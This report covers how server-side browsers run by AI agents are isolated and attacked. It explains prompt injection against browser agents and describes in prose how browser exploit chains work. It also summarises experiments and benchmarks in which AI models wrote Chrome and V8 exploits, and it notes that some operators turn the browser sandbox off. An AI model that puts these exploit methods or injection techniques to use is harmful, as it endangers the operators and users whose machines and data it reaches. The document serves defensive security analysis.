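# Micro-VM isolation for browser-using AI agents against browser exploits from malicious web pages

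## Browser agents and the layers of isolation around their browsers

A browser agent is an AI system that completes tasks for a person or company by operating a web browser. It opens pages, clicks, types and fills in forms. Perplexity's Comet, Google's Chrome Auto Browse and Skyvern are examples. Some agents work inside the browser on the user's computer. Others drive a browser on a server, often one of many that the operator runs side by side for different customers.

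When a server-side agent opens a web page, it runs a stranger's code on the operator's machine. If that code exploits a flaw in the browser, its author can take the browser over. To limit the damage, micro-VM isolation gives each session (one run of a browser for one user's task) its own small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, and destroys the machine when the session ends. In *Session management*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes this design for the browser service it rents to agent developers. How much protection the virtual machine adds depends on how the browser runs, what other layers of isolation surround it, and what an attacker wants from it.

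### From request to result

Suppose a user asks an agent to add an item to an online to-do list. The harness, the program around the language model, sends the model the request and a list of available actions. The model can't access the web directly, so it produces a structured request to open an address. The harness passes this to a driver, a code library that controls a browser remotely. Microsoft's Playwright, a common driver, sends the command to Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Google Chrome. Chromium fetches the page, runs its scripts and works out its layout. The driver then collects the page's state, and the harness adds it to the model's context.

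In the example in Playwright's *Getting Started*, the first snapshot of such a page contains a heading and a text box with the reference "e5". The model has the driver type "Buy groceries" into e5, and the next snapshot shows a list entry and a count of one remaining item. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an observe-then-act loop, which repeats until the agent finishes the task or needs the user.

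A snapshot of this kind comes from the accessibility tree, the outline that browsers maintain for screen readers, and is far shorter than the page. In one example from *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), a single form field took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of snapshot. The alternative is to give the model a screenshot, and it replies with coordinates. Screenshots show overlays and unlabelled buttons that a snapshot can miss, but models often misplace clicks on small targets such as the 24-pixel cells of a date picker, so Vardanyan combines the two. Either choice leaves the browser exposed to exploits, because Chromium has to process the page before it can produce a snapshot or a screenshot, and an exploit runs during that processing.

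In its developer guide, OpenAI describes a computer tool that returns an ordered list of clicks and keystrokes for the developer's application to carry out. For its GPT-6 Astra model, however, OpenAI recommends keeping the same loop but having the model write a short program, using Playwright or a similar library, which the application runs in an isolated environment.

On a server, the browser is usually headless: a full browser that a program runs without a visible window. Chrome's headless mode was once a separate implementation, but according to Kvitek's *Chrome Headless mode*, it now shares its code with ordinary Chrome. A server-side browser therefore includes the JavaScript engine, the video-call components, the PDF reader and dozens of audio and video decoders. Li and Wang's *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper*, written at Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, compares launching such a browser to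 launching a "micro operating system", any part of which may contain a flaw that lets an attacker run code.

The browser does not have to belong to the agent's developer. *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser* describes an AWS service in which the customer's Playwright program connects over the network to a remote Chrome. A session lasts 15 minutes by default, but the customer can set a different limit of up to eight hours and run many sessions at once.

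### How this differs from a person browsing

Web security assumes a human user. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, gives some examples: browsers block pop-ups until the user clicks something, require permission before a site can use the camera, and show the site's address so that the user can judge it. When an agent controls the browser, no one may be watching. AWS offers customers an optional live view of the session. Chrome's own agent, by contrast, works in a tab on the user's computer. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a running log of the agent's steps, a pause control, and confirmations before payments and other sensitive actions.

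When an agent browses alone, no person helps choose which pages to visit or has the chance to close a tab that looks wrong, although a person watching the screen would probably not notice a browser exploit either. Li and Wang encountered an extreme case. An AI search product refused to open their test address, but its crawler visited three days later, while their server was still running. A background indexing system, which users could not see and no product document mentioned, was collecting the addresses that users had asked about.

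Agents also visit many sites, because their tasks often require it. Those sites usually load content from others. By figures that Iqbal cites, third-party content appears on 92% of web pages, and the median site among the thousand most popular draws on 66 third parties. The text of a page can also influence where the agent goes next, since the model chooses its next action partly from what it has just read. To get a person to open a malicious page, an attacker has to show them a link and make it tempting, but a sentence in a product review on a respectable shopping site may be enough to send an agent there. Before Chrome's agent moves to a new site, a separate model that never sees the page's content checks whether the site is relevant to the task. An operator who assembles an agent from a model and a driver has no such check unless they build one.

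The difference that most increases the harm an exploit can do is where the browser runs. A browser on a laptop has one user and is usually separate from a company's production systems. Li and Wang found that AI companies typically keep server-side browsers in shared pools, in long-running containers that serve several products and many users. These containers may be on the same network segment as databases and internal services. Their environment variables, the settings a program inherits from whatever started it, may contain passwords or access keys. Cloud servers also commonly have a metadata service, an internal address where a program on the server can get temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. Some of this access is deliberate. For example, an AWS customer can attach a role to the browser that lets it use other AWS resources. OpenAI advises developers to start the browser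 with an empty environment so that it inherits none of the host's variables.

### The layers, from the page outward

Chromium divides its work among several processes. The renderer process parses a page and runs its JavaScript, and it has few privileges. Pages from different sites usually get different renderers. The V8 sandbox, named after Chrome's JavaScript engine, adds another barrier inside the renderer. It confines the memory that compiled JavaScript can read or write to one region, so that a bug in the engine does not immediately expose the rest of the process. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI systems that search the browser for bugs, rates escapes from this region as very valuable finds and bugs that stay within it as less valuable.

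The browser sandbox is a set of operating-system restrictions on the renderer. On Linux, according to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, the renderer starts in an empty, read-only directory, cannot see other processes and has no direct access to the network. A filter called seccomp blocks any system call (a program's request to the operating system) that is not on its list of permitted calls. For anything more, the renderer must send a message to a more privileged process. The main browser process has no sandbox. An attacker who controls a renderer can therefore look for a flaw in a more privileged process or in the parts of the operating system that the permitted calls can reach. Many server operators turn the sandbox off with the flag `--no-sandbox`, mostly to get Chrome to start inside a container.

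A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and users. From the inside, it looks much like a separate machine, but it shares the kernel of the host, the physical or virtual server on which sessions run. AWS states that in ECS Managed Instances, one of its container services, workloads on the same instance share the Linux kernel, the network interface, memory and temporary storage.

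The kernel is the core of the operating system. It manages memory, files and devices, and handles system calls. It is listed as a layer, but it is less a separate barrier than the basis of the previous two, because the browser sandbox and the container both consist of rules that the kernel enforces. If an attacker can reach a suitable kernel flaw from inside the renderer, that one bug may let them bypass both.

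A virtual machine changes this because it has its own kernel. The processor's virtualisation features separate the guest (the operating system and programs inside) from the host, where a program called the virtual machine monitor creates the machine and emulates its devices. An attacker who compromises the guest's kernel still has to get through the monitor or the host to escape the virtual machine. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few emulated devices, and it starts fast enough for an operator to create one per session. Fargate, an AWS container service, is also built on virtual machines, and AWS states that no Fargate workload shares a kernel, network interface or memory with another.

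Product descriptions can blur the line between containers and virtual machines. AWS's general introduction to its hosted browser describes a "containerized environment", while its session documentation from the preview release describes a dedicated microVM for each session. Both can be true, since a container can run inside a virtual machine. But a buyer who reads only that a session is "isolated" cannot tell whether the browser uses the host's kernel or a virtual machine's own.

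The outermost layer is the set of network rules, enforced outside the session, that limit which addresses the session may contact. Machine isolation cannot replace these rules, because if the virtual machine has a route to the company's database, so does an attacker inside it. Li and Wang recommend putting browsers in a separate network zone that can reach the internet but nothing internal. They also recommend testing this by trying to contact the metadata service and the databases from inside the browser's container and confirming that the attempts fail.

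### Zero-days and n-days

To cross a layer, an attacker needs a mistake in its configuration or a vulnerability in it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix. Google's yearly count uses a narrower definition, including only vulnerabilities that somebody maliciously exploited before a patch was public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10%, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues read this decline as a sign that browser hardening works, but add that attackers have become better at hiding, and the count can only cover what somebody detected and disclosed.

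An n-day is a vulnerability with a published fix that the target has not yet installed. Attackers have little time to exploit one on desktops, because Chrome updates most users within days. But Li and Wang describe teams that keep old, well-tested browser images on their servers because a new version might change how pages render. Until those teams update, an attacker can study the fix and the published details instead of having to find a new vulnerability. Prompt updates protect against n-days but not zero-days. A virtual machine does not prevent either kind of exploit in the browser, but it limits what both can reach.

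### What the attacker gains

The most immediate harm from a browser exploit is theft of the current session's data: the pages the agent has open, the cookies that keep it logged in, the files it has downloaded, and anything the user supplied for the task. The attacker can also alter what the browser returns to the model, so that the agent reports or acts on false information. A virtual machine does little to prevent either harm because the attacker and the data are both inside it.

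Separate virtual machines are meant to keep an attacker in one session from reaching those of other tenants (customers whose sessions share the same hosts). If several users' tasks run in one browser or container, the attacker may need no further exploit to reach them. If each session has its own container, the attacker can still use a kernel flaw to cross between them. Even with separate virtual machines, the customer's software must track which session belongs to which user, because AWS warns that its agent service does not enforce this. If that software gives one user's session to another, the data is exposed without any exploit.

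An attacker may also gain control of the host or the internal network. Both give the attacker access to the operator's own systems beyond the browser. Controlling the host requires an escape, meaning code execution or data access outside the boundary meant to confine the program, but an attacker may need only an open route and an accessible credential to control the internal network.

### Browser exploits and prompt injection

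All of this concerns an attacker who exploits the browser to run their own code on the machine. The attack most people associate with browser agents is prompt injection, in which text on a page misleads the model into doing something the user did not ask for. Parker calls it the primary new threat to agentic browsers. During an injection, the browser works as designed, and the agent itself clicks the button or sends the message using the user's logins. Chromium's developers make the same distinction in their bug rules. They treat code execution in the renderer as a security bug, but not the use of a crafted prompt to get harmful output from an AI feature.

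Researchers who work on prompt injection mostly leave browser exploits out of scope. Zverev and colleagues assume a sound browser. Their system tracks which content is untrusted or confidential, and it stops untrusted content from influencing the wrong actions and confidential content from leaking through them. It blocked every attack in their tests, even when they let the attacker dictate the model's reply to any untrusted input. Iqbal, who also assumes an uncompromised browser, has the model consider one page element at a time. With this design 12.8% of attacks got past the planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional design, and none of the 12.8% got further than a request for the user's consent. *ceLLMate* (2025) restricts the web requests that the browser may send for a given task. A virtual machine would have stopped none of the attacks in these tests, because an injected instruction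 to post a private message needs only the permissions the agent already has. Conversely, a rule about which buttons the agent may click does not stop an attacker who is running code in the browser, because that attacker does not need to click anything.

Prompt injection and browser exploits are not entirely separate threats. When the model writes programs for the application to run, as OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, an injection that gets the model to write a hostile program gives the attacker code execution without any browser flaw. The isolation around that program then matters just as it would after an exploit. Injection can also help an attacker who already has a working exploit, because a few persuasive lines on a site the agent already visits can lead its browser to the page that carries the exploit.

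## How a web page takes over a browser, and what such an exploit costs

A web page usually needs more than one bug to take over a browser. Chrome's defences are layered, so an attacker has to chain exploits, using the access gained from one flaw to exploit the next. The cost of a chain depends on how many flaws it needs and whether the attacker has to discover them or can work them out from the vendor's published fixes. In 2026, AI systems made both kinds of work much cheaper. But few of the chains that researchers have publicly described include the last step, escaping the browser sandbox.

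### The stages of an attack

An attack usually starts in V8 or in the code that lays out the page, because both process whatever a site sends. V8's optimizations for speed make it a tempting target. A JavaScript variable can hold a number and later hold text, and checking its type takes time. V8 records the types that a function receives. Once the function has run often enough, V8 compiles it into machine code without the checks that seem unnecessary. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the security firm Calif's account of its own attack on Chrome, gives the example of a function that adds two values. If the function has received only whole numbers, V8 can reduce it to a plain addition.

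Sometimes the compiler leaves out a check that the program still needs. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes one such bug, CVE-2026-15903, which Google has since fixed. The compiler skipped a step when converting values to integers, so an undefined value became an unexpectedly large number. If a script then used that number as a position in an array, the compiler could also omit the check that the position was inside the array, which let the script read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects.

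After this first stage, the attacker can read and change memory inside the V8 sandbox, but this access is of limited use. Objects in the sandbox refer to things outside it through bounded positions in a table, so a corrupted object does not lead straight to the rest of the process. Chrome also usually gives each site its own renderer, so most of the data the attacker can now read came from their own page.

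To get out of the region, the attacker needs a second bug, in the code that connects the V8 sandbox to the rest of the renderer. Many chains also need a flaw that leaks a memory address, because the operating system loads code and data at random locations. The attacker can then read and write any memory in the renderer process, and usually needs no further bug to run instructions of their choosing.

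The attacker now controls the renderer, but the browser sandbox still keeps the attacker's code away from the user's files and the network. The attacker is better placed to escape the sandbox, however, because native code, unlike an ordinary script, can make any system call that the filter permits and send malformed messages to Chrome's more privileged processes.

Calif describes three ways to escape the browser sandbox. The attacker can exploit the main browser process directly, exploit the operating system's kernel, or go through a process that is restricted but has more privileges than the renderer, such as the GPU process, which handles graphics. An attacker who controls the main browser process can reach whatever the user account Chrome runs under can reach, including every open tab, stored cookies, downloads and the network. On a server, that account is inside a container or virtual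 machine, along with any credentials the operator left there.

An operator who starts Chrome with `--no-sandbox` removes this last stage. *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), a report by the security company Hacktron on an experiment with desktop programs that contain Chromium, says a full chain takes three bugs with the browser sandbox on and two with it off. With the sandbox off, an attacker no longer needs a sandbox escape, the type of bug in the chain that AI systems have least often supplied.

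In bug reports, "sandbox" can mean either barrier, which causes confusion. A "sandbox escape" in V8 usually gives access to the renderer's memory, not the user's files.

### Calif's chain

Three people built Calif's attack part-time between March and June 2026. It needed five vulnerabilities, three to take over the renderer and two for the GPU process. One researcher, Quang Luong, found all five, though he had almost no prior experience in browser research.

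The first bug was in Maglev, one of V8's compilers. V8's garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer uses. To avoid searching all memory each time, V8 keeps a list of references from long-lived objects to recent ones and updates it whenever a program stores such a reference. Maglev skips the update where it appears unnecessary. Here it skipped a necessary one, so the collector freed an object that the script could still use. This is called a use-after-free. If the attacker can fill the freed space with their own data, V8 will treat that data as a valid object.

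This gave Calif access inside the V8 sandbox. A second flaw, in a feature that connects JavaScript to WebAssembly (a compact code format that browsers also run), let the team escape the sandbox and execute code. A third, in an old text-handling feature, leaked the information needed for the escape. One of the two GPU flaws leaked memory contents, and the other gave control of the process.

Luong found the first GPU flaw in early March and the V8 flaws about a month later. The team had working renderer exploits within two weeks of finding those bugs, and reported them to Google. It demonstrated the whole chain on Windows in early May, then spent several more weeks, on and off, raising its reliability to nearly 100%. Calif's experienced team estimates that leading offensive security firms used to need six months to a year of full-time work for the same result.

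Google paid $117,000 for the flaws through its Chrome reward programme, which gives some idea of what a vendor will pay to have such bugs reported. The payment does not show what the flaws cost to find, and Calif gives no figure for its own time or its AI subscriptions.

Calif used Gemini, Claude and Codex for most of the work. For the GPU bugs, the researchers chose what information to give Gemini, asked it for a shortlist of exploitable flaws and debated the candidates with it. With little guidance, Claude and Codex made the tedious series of small adjustments needed to arrange the browser's memory so that the right data would land in the freed space. The team then got stuck in the GPU process, where it could read memory only as coordinates that Chrome drew as pixels, and did not know how to turn the pixels back into exact bytes. Claude solved this by suggesting Sterbenz's lemma, a result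 about when a computer can subtract two floating-point numbers without rounding error.

Claude failed at a different step, when the team left it to move the exploit from V8's standalone test program into the real browser, where one of the conditions the exploit relied on was missing. It tried many strategies without success, then solved the problem as soon as a researcher gave it a one-line hint. So in spring 2026 a novice with AI help could do work that had required specialists, but Calif does not think either the people or the models could have done it alone.

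The chain ends in the GPU process, which is still restricted, so an attacker would need at least one more flaw to control the machine. Calif also showed a technique for the GPU stage on Linux, the usual system on servers, where it found the protections harder to beat. If a server ran Chrome with `--no-sandbox`, an attacker would not need the GPU part of the chain, because the three renderer flaws would give access to everything Chrome's account could reach.

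### The zero-days that attackers used in 2026

Calif reported the flaws it found to Google. When attackers keep a flaw secret, the public learns of it only after somebody notices an exploit in use. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) counts eight Chrome flaws already exploited in attacks that Google had patched in 2026 by November 10: one in February, two in March, one each in April and June, two in early September and one in November.

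At least two of the eight were in V8. The September one, CVE-2026-87491, let a malicious page write outside the memory it should have used. *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the official description, which says the flaw allowed code execution "inside the sandbox". An attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the browser sandbox, and Google did not disclose whether the people exploiting this one had one. The flaw was rated only medium severity, and the researcher who reported it received $2,500. That rating and reward make sense for a desktop user whose browser sandbox is on, but for an operator who has switched it off, a flaw of this kind is far more serious than its rating suggests.

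The November flaw was a use-after-free in the component that reads XML, a format for structured text. The V8 sandbox is meant to contain bugs in V8, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in another component may be able to skip it. Hardening the JavaScript engine makes one way into the renderer more difficult, but a full browser has many others.

Zero-days stay open for different lengths of time. Google released a fix for the September V8 flaw on September 8, more than a month after a researcher at Seoul National University reported it on August 6. Google patched the XML flaw within about four days of an anonymous report. Neither interval includes the time that attackers had the exploit before anyone reported the flaw.

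Eight is therefore a minimum, as was Charrier and colleagues' count for 2025. Attacks on browser agents may be especially easy to miss, because the operator may delete the browser and the evidence in it minutes after the attack.

### Exploits from published fixes

An attacker does not need a zero-day if the target's browser is out of date. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks use known vulnerabilities that companies have not yet patched. Google tries to limit this by withholding the details of a bug until most users have the update. But V8's source code and every change to it are public. A skilled reader can see from a fix which code was wrong and, with some effort, work out how to exploit it. That work used to take scarce experts weeks, which was much of what protected people who updated late.

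Mohan Pedhapati, the chief technical officer of Hacktron, tested twice in 2026 how much of the work an AI system could do. In the first experiment, published in April, he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to attack Chrome 138, which was nine major versions old but still used inside the Discord chat program. The model read V8's published fixes, looking for a flaw it could use. Most of the effort went into this search, and the model tried 27 approaches that failed over 22 sessions. Pedhapati eventually chose a flaw for it, one that Google had only just fixed. For the second stage, he picked an already public escape from the V8 sandbox, and Claude combined the two.

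The exploit opened the computer's calculator, the usual way to show that an attacker can start any program. It took a week, $2,283 in model fees and about 20 hours of Pedhapati's time. He spent those hours noticing when the model was repeating itself and ending sessions that were making no progress. He didn't teach it how to write exploits, and he didn't use the debugging tools himself. He ran the test browser with its sandbox turned off (`--no-sandbox`) to match Discord's main window.

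The safe period after a fix can be short. A researcher reported the first flaw to Google on March 25, and Pedhapati published his account three weeks later. When Pedhapati tried that part of the exploit on his own everyday Chrome, it worked because he had not yet clicked the update button.

About three months after the first experiment, Pedhapati repeated it with newer models and a recent browser, Chrome 149 (*Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*). The models again started from published security fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced a working exploit in three days for $1,596.89, with what Pedhapati calls limited nudges. It delegated about 70% of the investigation to 74 copies of itself, and it usually dropped an approach once the evidence went against it. Grok 4.5 and a cheaper setting of GPT-5.6 Sol both leaked some addresses but could not gain full access to memory outside the V8 sandbox,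 and Pedhapati stopped them.

The result is probably not a full chain in the sense used here, although he calls it a "full Chrome chain". All three flaws he lists are in V8, and none crosses the browser sandbox. He gave the models a build with the V8 sandbox on, but does not state whether the browser sandbox was on in the final demonstration. It was probably off, as it had been in April, because the demonstration ends with the renderer starting another program, which the browser sandbox should prevent. The $1,600 therefore bought control of a renderer or, on a server that uses `--no-sandbox`, of everything Chrome's account can reach.

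These are single runs by a company that sells AI security testing, and the price excludes spending on the two failed models and Pedhapati's own time. A second attempt might cost several times as much or fail. But Anthropic got a similar result from a larger sample. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working code-execution exploits for eight of them without help.

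Anthropic adds that a real attack has other steps, such as finding a target, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. In Pedhapati's first experiment, an attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit to Discord's desktop program. Delivery is much easier against a browser agent, because its work involves opening strangers' pages.

The browser sandbox is a bigger obstacle. In a separate project with Mozilla, Anthropic had Claude write exploits for Firefox and concluded that the browser's defences, above all its sandbox, would have stopped these attacks from doing wider damage. Anthropic also noted that flaws that let attackers escape the sandbox do turn up, and that exploits like Claude's are a necessary part of a complete attack.

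### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Individual demonstrations are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds, but two benchmarks from May 2026 measure this on large sets of real vulnerabilities. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets through a sequence of 16 capabilities. These start with running the faulty code and crashing the program, progress to reading and writing inside the V8 sandbox and then outside it, and end with executing arbitrary code. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, whether the agent achieves unauthorised code execution, and covers many more programs.

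| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 41, all in V8 | 898: 185 in V8, 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel |
| What the agent receives | Source code, a short description and the fix | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but by default not the fix |
| V8 sandbox | On | Off in the main test, on in a second run |
| Limit | 300 turns | Two hours |
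| Proof of success | Automatic tests for each capability, with random values that the agent cannot guess | A secret that only unauthorised code can read, and an AI judge who confirms that the agent used the intended flaw |

Both benchmarks run V8 in its standalone test program, which has no browser sandbox to escape. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that a model can take over renderers.

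In May, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested could regularly reach the faulty code and crash V8, but they got little further. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, executed arbitrary code, and it did so on one of the 41 flaws and only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, executed arbitrary code on 18. The weaker models did best on one kind of WebAssembly bug and made almost no progress on bugs in V8's optimising compilers, which require the attacker to reason about several stages of compilation at once. The type of bug made little difference to Mythos Preview's results. Hints during the task made little difference too, according to The Decoder, raising its average from 9.55 to 9.90 of the 16 capabilities and the number of flaws on which it reached the top level to 21.

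*ExploitGym* gives the clearest measure of how much the defences help. With protections off, Mythos Preview exploited 38 of the 185 V8 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 27 and GPT-5.4 exploited 15. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the V8 sandbox and random memory addresses switched on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 17 and GPT-5.5 on three, while GPT-5.4 succeeded on none. The defences therefore stopped only about half of the strongest model's exploits, though they stopped all of GPT-5.4's, and the two models are only months apart.

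The agents also often exploited a different flaw from the one they were assigned. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but in 90 of those it used a different flaw. Sometimes it came across a more useful bug near the original. More rarely, agents decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for an entirely new one. An attacker targeting an old browser could use any flaw that works, so the official success rates understate the risk from software with many unpatched flaws.

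When both benchmarks were new, Epoch AI, a research group, described them as unsaturated, meaning that their scores could still distinguish between strong models. Less than four months later, on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen information about the older flaws during training, so it also tested Astra on 20 severe V8 vulnerabilities made public between June and August. Astra exploited these to execute code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far less text. During the test, it also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit chain.

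Scores on ExploitGym are lower but rising. The best result in May was Mythos Preview's 157 successes, or about 17%. In November, OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5%, up from 32.1% for its predecessor, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), a Chinese news report. The May and November results are only loosely comparable, because OpenAI has rebuilt both ExploitGym and ExploitBench to run in its own secured systems. It has also described ExploitBench as the test that leaves more defences on, including the V8 sandbox, which suggests that its ExploitGym scores come from the easier setting. A score of 100% on ExploitGym may be impossible, because many of its V8 tasks come from crashes that automated testing found, and some of those bugs may have no practical exploit.

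### AI systems that find their own flaws

Benchmarks mostly give the model a known vulnerability, but a zero-day attack also requires finding a new one. Within about a month, OpenAI went from announcing that its models had produced parts of an exploit chain to announcing a complete one. In August, it reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two unknown V8 flaws. The first was the integer conversion bug described at the start of this section, and the second let an attacker escape the V8 sandbox. Together they allowed code execution in the renderer. OpenAI's researchers confirmed both flaws and reported them to Google.

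In an assessment led by human experts, Astra attacked what OpenAI calls a hardened browser and operating system. It found previously unknown vulnerabilities and built an exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine as soon as the browser opened an HTML file. The chain covered every stage from page to machine, including the one that Calif's chain had only half completed and Pedhapati's runs never attempted. Separately, Astra combined several operating-system flaws to give an ordinary user account full administrator control.

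OpenAI does not name the browser or say how many flaws the chain used, how long it took or how much the experts contributed. Without those details, nobody can estimate the cost of a full zero-day chain the way Pedhapati did for an n-day chain. But the result does show that an AI system can supply the last link. An operator who relies on the browser sandbox alone is now assuming that attackers don't have access to such a model.

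For now, most attackers probably do not have unrestricted access. OpenAI released Astra broadly in September with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity and reserves its most advanced cyber abilities for approved users (*Safety overview*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and there are further filters behind the model. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with its normal filters on, the filters blocked every attempt to write an exploit. A criminal therefore needs more than computing time. They also need a way around the safeguards, a stolen account or a model without safeguards. Models without safeguards are improving. Axios reported in June that some open-source models were already finding bugs at a level similar to Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, although finding a bug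 is easier than exploiting it.

### Whether faster fixes cancel the advantage

Defenders can use the same models, which is the best reason to doubt that browsers are becoming less safe. Google and Mozilla can search their own code before an attacker does, with better access and no safeguards in their way. The September Chrome release that fixed the exploited V8 flaw also fixed 229 other vulnerabilities. Markovic does not say how many of those were found by AI tools, but GPT-5.6-Cyber did find the pair of V8 flaws, which a person then confirmed and Google fixed. Attackers can no longer use bugs fixed this way against an up-to-date browser. If browsers never gained new flaws, defenders with good models would eventually run out of flaws to fix.

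There is little sign yet that the supply of undiscovered browser flaws is running low. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities*, 2026), even though earlier AI models had already examined the browser for security problems. The new model also rated 30 known issues as more serious than people had thought, according to 凤凰网. Each stronger model seems to find bugs that the last one missed, and developers keep adding new code. Whoever first uses a new model on the browser benefits, so it matters a great deal that vendors and approved defenders get access before attackers do.

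Fixes also help attackers against anyone who has not installed them. A release with 230 fixes gives attackers a public list of places to look for holes in an operator's three-month-old browser, and Pedhapati's models needed little more than such a list. Before AI, most of those fixes would never have led to exploits, because the few people who could write them had other priorities. If an attempt costs one or two thousand dollars, an attacker can afford to try many.

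Faster fixing probably favours the defender on a laptop that updates itself within days, though zero-days remain. It helps much less with the outdated server-side browsers that Li and Wang describe. Their operators face more published flaws, and each one is cheaper to turn into an exploit. Many of them also run Chrome with `--no-sandbox`, which exposes them to the exploit chains that have become cheapest. Updating promptly and turning the browser sandbox back on would remove most of this risk, and would cost little compared with running a virtual machine for every session. Neither would have stopped a chain like Astra's, which used unknown flaws and escaped the sandbox. The damage from such an attack depends on what surrounds the browser.

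## Attacks on browsers that run on servers

Server-side browsers usually run in containers, where Chrome's sandbox often fails to start, so many teams switch it off. Two sets of intrusions published in 2026 show the risk. Researchers broke into several AI products and an analytics company through outdated browsers, in most cases without having to escape the browser sandbox.

### Why Chrome's sandbox fails to start in a container

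According to Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing*, the browser sandbox on Linux has two layers. One starts the renderer in new namespaces, which the kernel uses to give a group of processes its own view of some resource. Container software also relies on namespaces. The other is the seccomp filter on the renderer's system calls.

Creating a namespace used to require administrator rights. Most Linux systems now let ordinary programs create user namespaces, and Chrome depends on this. User namespaces also expose a lot of extra kernel code to attack, as Chromium's notes on Ubuntu acknowledge. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, has a default seccomp profile that blocks about 44 of the kernel's more than 300 system calls. Docker lists the calls for creating and joining namespaces among those it blocks. Under this profile, Chrome cannot set up the first layer of its sandbox and exits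 with the error "No usable sandbox!"

Apart from Docker's profile, running the browser as root, the Linux administrator account, also makes Chromium's sandbox unavailable. The official Playwright image uses root by default, according to Playwright's *Docker*. Ubuntu has also restricted user namespaces since version 23.10. It exempts Google Chrome in its usual folder, but not the copies of Chrome that drivers and agent tools download.

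A team that controls its own servers can fix all of this. For untrusted websites, Playwright's developers recommend running the browser under an ordinary user account and adding permission to create and join namespaces to Docker's default profile. The Docker example in *Troubleshooting*, a help page for Puppeteer, another common driver, instead gives the container the much broader SYS_ADMIN privilege, which, according to Docker's list, also controls mounting file systems and loading certain programs into the kernel.

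Both changes loosen the container's restrictions to make the browser safer. The modified profile is probably a good trade for a browser that opens untrusted pages, because without a browser sandbox any renderer exploit gives the attacker direct access to the container. But the team may not have this option, since Li and Wang note that some container platforms withhold the permissions Chrome needs, to guard against attacks on the container itself.

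Adding `--no-sandbox`, by contrast, takes a few seconds and works everywhere. Docker's profile interferes only with the sandbox's namespace layer, but the flag turns off both that layer and the system-call filter. Chromium's developers provide the flag for testing, and their notes on Ubuntu warn that nobody should ever use it to browse the open web.

### What drivers and agent frameworks do by default

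Playwright's *BrowserType* lists Chromium's sandbox as off by default, so users do not have to add `--no-sandbox` themselves. In the note to Playwright's *fix*, the code change that introduced this default, the developers explained that users kept struggling with the sandbox, that the proper solution needed a special Docker profile, and that most people ended up passing the flag anyway. They wrote that the change "saves our users a hassle".

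This default makes sense for a company that uses Playwright to test its own website, because the browser runs only the company's code. Playwright's developers likewise intend their Docker image for testing and development, and do not recommend using it to visit untrusted sites. But agents mostly visit untrusted sites, and a developer who builds an agent on Playwright gets the testing default unless they know to change it.

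Puppeteer leaves Chrome's sandbox on and lets Chrome crash if the sandbox cannot start. In the 2025 version of their help page, Puppeteer's developers strongly discourage running without the sandbox, yet they tell people who use GitLab's automated build service or the hosting platform Heroku to pass `--no-sandbox`. The official Puppeteer image already runs Chrome under an ordinary account, but the operator still has to grant the container permission to create namespaces, as *How to run Puppeteer in Docker without the crashes*, by the browser-hosting company Browserless, points out. In an older GitHub discussion, *Start browser with sandbox enabled*, a Browserless maintainer confirmed that the company's own container added `--no-sandbox` because it came without a seccomp profile.

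Tools made for AI agents tend to turn the browser's sandbox on or off depending on where they are running. Browser Use's *All Parameters*, the settings reference for a popular open-source agent framework, lists the sandbox as on by default "except in Docker". According to agent-browser's *Chrome*, the command-line tool adds `--no-sandbox` automatically when it detects Docker, a similar program called Podman, or the root account. Microsoft offers a server that lets a language model call Playwright directly. Playwright's *Configuration* lists a switch for turning the browser's sandbox on or off, but in Mintlify's copy of the setup instructions, the command for running the server as a long-lived Docker service includes `--no-sandbox`.

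Disabling the sandbox automatically is convenient, but developers can easily overlook it. When Chrome crashes under Puppeteer, the developer has to decide what to do about the sandbox. A developer using agent-browser can test the agent on a laptop with the sandbox on, then move it into a container and never notice that the sandbox is off. Operators can check which sandbox layers are active by opening Chromium's internal page, `chrome://sandbox`, inside the container where the agent runs.

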